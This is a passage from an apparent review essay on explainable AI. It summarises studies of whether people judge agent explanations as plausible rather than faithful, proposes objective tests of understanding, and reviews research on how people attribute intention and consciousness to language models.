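None of these ratings could measure faithfulness. The blue car was an animation, the writers guessed its reasons from the film, and the raters compared those guesses with the same film. A high rating means that an explanation is plausible, in that it fits what viewers expect a driver to be doing. People who watched the CoinRun agent in training would probably prefer "it runs right to get the coin" to "it runs right", even though the first explanation is false. The raters in the car study also preferred longer explanations, though a longer explanation is no more likely to be true.

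There may still be a good reason for the preference. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that purposes stay the same when circumstances change, since a driver who intends to get home will take another road if the usual one is closed. An explanation by purpose therefore implies more about new situations than one that names only what triggered the action. This helps if the purpose is right, but a wrong purpose misleads people in more situations. Somebody who wrongly believes that the warehouse robot leaves to recharge will also be wrong about what it does after a battery swap. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether the explanations that people liked would help them predict the car.

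Other experiments show that people accept false explanations. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 604 American adults each answered eight hard factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictitious language model that gave an answer and an explanation every time. One question was whether people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. They can, but in the false version Theta's explanation was that the site was protected and out of reach of ordinary divers.

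| Theta's response | How often people gave the same answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | 70.7% |
| Incorrect | 79.7% |
| Consistent with itself | 85.2% |
| Contradicts itself | 62.3% |

The difference between correct and incorrect responses could be due to chance, or to mistaken beliefs that people already held. Either way, the falsehood of an explanation didn't put people off, whereas contradictions did. Readers can notice a contradiction without knowing anything about the subject. That gives them little protection against a false account of a policy, which can be perfectly consistent. (Theta explained facts and not an agent's actions, and it never answered without an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations added.)

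Asking readers how sure they are doesn't solve the problem. Freire and colleagues describe three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people worked on reasoning puzzles, some with an AI assistant. Faulty advice made people do worse than those who had no assistant, yet consulting the assistant made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

### Measuring what people have understood

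In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) propose testing what people can do with an explanation, as well as asking what they think of it. They illustrate their tests with a small game in which farmers grow crops, skeletons try to kill everyone, and soldiers protect the farmers. The agent being explained controls one of the soldiers.

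| Test | What the participant does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Says where the soldier will move next | The answer may be easy to guess, and one move reveals little about a long plan |
| Goal | Picks the soldier's goal from a list, such as protecting the villager or only killing skeletons | The explanation may contain the answer |
| Sub-goal | Picks what the soldier is trying to do over the next few moves | Researchers don't agree on what a sub-goal is |
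| Changed situation | Alters the scene so that the soldier acts differently | Finding the smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computing |
| Teamwork | Works alongside the soldier | The team may do well without any explanation |

The goal test is poorly suited to explanations by purpose because they state the goal, which gives participants the answer. The answer key can also be wrong. Gyevnar and Towers suggest training several policies with different rewards and treating each policy's reward as its goal. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, so a participant who correctly said that it runs to the end of the level would be marked wrong.

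It is better to ask what the agent will do in situations where rival purposes lead to different actions. Suppose a robot follows the four-hour clock, and people who have read no explanation predict 60 per cent of its decisions correctly. On ordinary days, the true explanation, "it leaves every four hours", and the false one, "it leaves to recharge when its battery is low", might both raise this to 90 per cent. But when asked about a robot with a worn battery, readers of the false explanation could do worse than people who had read nothing. A study that asked only about ordinary days, or had no group without an explanation, would miss this.

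Gyevnar and Towers list the four prediction tests under debugging, although none of them requires anyone to find a fault. A more direct test would be to plant a fault, for example by training a robot to ignore its charge reading, and count how many engineers identify the cause. Experimenters should also record how often the engineers blame a working part, because a convincing but false explanation could make them quicker to replace the wrong component.

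For teamwork, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score, how long it takes, and how often its members get in each other's way. In their example, the soldier tells a human-controlled villager that it is about to cross a bridge because a skeleton is coming from the south. The villager can then move closer to the soldier and carry on farming. If teams that repeatedly receive such explanations have higher final scores than teams that don't, the explanations have helped, whatever the players thought of them. An explanation can help in this way without being faithful, because the player only has to know where the soldier is going.

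### Planning, wanting and feeling

The conceptual question of whether something could have an intention without any experience is separate from the question of whether people who read "the robot intends to recharge" go on to suppose that the robot feels something. Readers might confuse intention with experience even if the two are separable in principle, or keep them apart even if Searle was right that they are inseparable. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) makes a related distinction between whether a system is conscious and what leads people to think it is.

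In *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people compare characters such as a baby, a frog, a robot and God on 18 mental capacities. The answers varied mainly along two dimensions, which the psychologists called "experience" (including hunger, pain and joy) and "agency" (including planning, memory and self-control). People thought God had a great deal of agency and little experience, so they evidently don't treat having a mind as a single property. The 18 capacities didn't include intending. They did include two of its components, but planning fell under agency and desire under experience.

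In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people think it natural to say that a company intends or wants something, but odd to say that it is feeling upset. They took this as evidence that people attribute experience only to things with the right kind of body, but attribute intentions more freely.

Their critics offered other explanations. Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery (2009) objected that companies differ from people in what they do as well as in what they are made of, and either difference might explain the answers. Adam Arico (2010) found that people accepted sentences about a group's feelings more readily when the sentences included some context, which the original ones often lacked. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian (2010) found that people in Hong Kong were more willing than Americans to attribute feelings to groups. Mark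 Phelan, Arico and Shaun Nichols (2013) argued that someone who says "the company wants to expand" is usually talking about the people in it. This last objection matters most for robots, because they have no members that people could be thinking of.

### Attributing consciousness to ChatGPT

Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, found that 67 per cent of a sample of Americans attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. People answered on a scale from 1 to 100, and any rating above 1 counted, however low. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 Americans, and 57 per cent chose a number above 1. But the median rating was 6, so at least half the sample thought ChatGPT was barely conscious, if at all. The second experiment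 also included a quiz, so the fall from 67 to 57 per cent may not reflect a change in public opinion.

The 410 participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 other mental states. Their ratings averaged 59.4 for states related to intelligence, such as planning, choosing and deciding, and 12.3 for states related to experience, such as fear, pleasure and hope. Ratings of consciousness correlated mainly with ratings of experience. Adding the intelligence ratings improved predictions of the consciousness ratings only modestly, with the evidence favouring the model that used both by about 4.5 to 1. This is good evidence that many people can believe that a system plans and decides without believing that it feels anything.

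In the quiz, participants picked which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answer after seeing advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. When the advice disagreed with them, they switched 58 per cent of the time, although it was no more accurate than their own answers. People who rated ChatGPT's intelligence highly took more of the advice, while people who rated its capacity for experience highly took slightly less. Explanations that make an agent seem clever may therefore be more likely to cause misplaced trust than ones that make it seem sentient.

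The word "intention" complicates this. Chen and colleagues had another 470 Americans rate language models on 40 capacities, then grouped the capacities whose ratings tended to rise and fall together. "Having intentions" fell into the group they call emotional, along with free will, holding beliefs and being self-aware, while reasoning and remembering fell into the cognitive group. On a scale from 1 to 7, the emotional group averaged 1.75 and the cognitive group 4.60. So people who readily say a language model reasons may still doubt that it intends anything, and "it intends to recharge" may suggest more to them than "it plans to recharge".

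The grouping doesn't prove that people infer feelings from intentions, because capacities that nearly everyone rates close to the minimum can end up in one group for that reason alone. People also use words like "want" without meaning them literally. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that users consistently attribute beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they acknowledge have none. Some of the people who wrote about what the blue car wanted may have been doing the same.

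People other than the public also connect intention with consciousness. A statement in the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?*, which publicised the 2024 survey, relates consciousness to the ability to make plans and act intentionally.

### Changing the wording

To test whether attributing intentions leads people to attribute experience, researchers have to change the first attribution and measure the second. Chen and colleagues came close to doing this. Before giving their ratings, most of the 470 participants watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long and based on one of Dennett's three ways of predicting a system. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third as companions with agency and intentions. The remaining participants watched no video.

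| Capacities | After the companion video | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, including intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by the same amount, 0.53 points. The overall effect persisted when the researchers left out the five capacities the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what the video said. But the video described a social partner as well as something with intentions, and either description could have caused the rise. The higher emotional average might also partly reflect higher ratings for intentions themselves. The experiment with Theta, nine months later, reproduced the effect, but four of its five "emotional" items were free will, thoughts, intentions and beliefs, and only the fifth, self-awareness, came close to measuring experience.

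Describing language models as machines or tools didn't lower people's ratings below those of participants who watched no video. The emotional ratings had little room to fall because they were already near the bottom of the scale, but the cognitive ratings didn't fall either. The machine video did have one useful effect in the later experiment, where its viewers agreed with Theta's self-contradictory responses 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 62.3 per cent for all participants.

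How an agent talks about itself may matter more to what people conclude about it than how others describe it. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026), phrases such as "I might be wrong", an emotional tone and references to a personal past all make language models seem more conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* cites similar results but adds that a cue which makes a model seem more conscious to one person can make it seem less so to another. An honest self-explanation should admit uncertainty, but doing so can make the agent seem more conscious. A developer could try having the agent put the admission in the third person, as in "the tests don't settle why the robot left", so that it isn't reflecting on itself.

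Wording affects even readers who never think about experience. Freire and colleagues cite a study by Petersen and Almor in which describing AI systems as agents rather than instruments changed how people divided responsibility for harm between a system and its creators. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this after a crash by explaining what its car "wanted", which would draw attention away from the people who designed it. Such an explanation can be true of the car's policy and still mislead people about who is responsible for the crash.

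Chen and colleagues varied general descriptions of language models, but the wording proposed earlier for the robot explains particular trips. An experiment on that wording could show everyone the same trips and test results but vary the explanation. One group would read that the robot goes to the bay in order to recharge, another that it intends to recharge, and a third that it intends to recharge but that the tests can't show whether it experiences anything. All three groups would then predict what the robot does when the power is off and rate how likely it is to feel anything. The caveat about experience would be worth keeping if it lowered the ratings of feeling without making the predictions worse. It could also raise those ratings, by suggesting the idea of a robot's experience to readers who hadn't thought of it.
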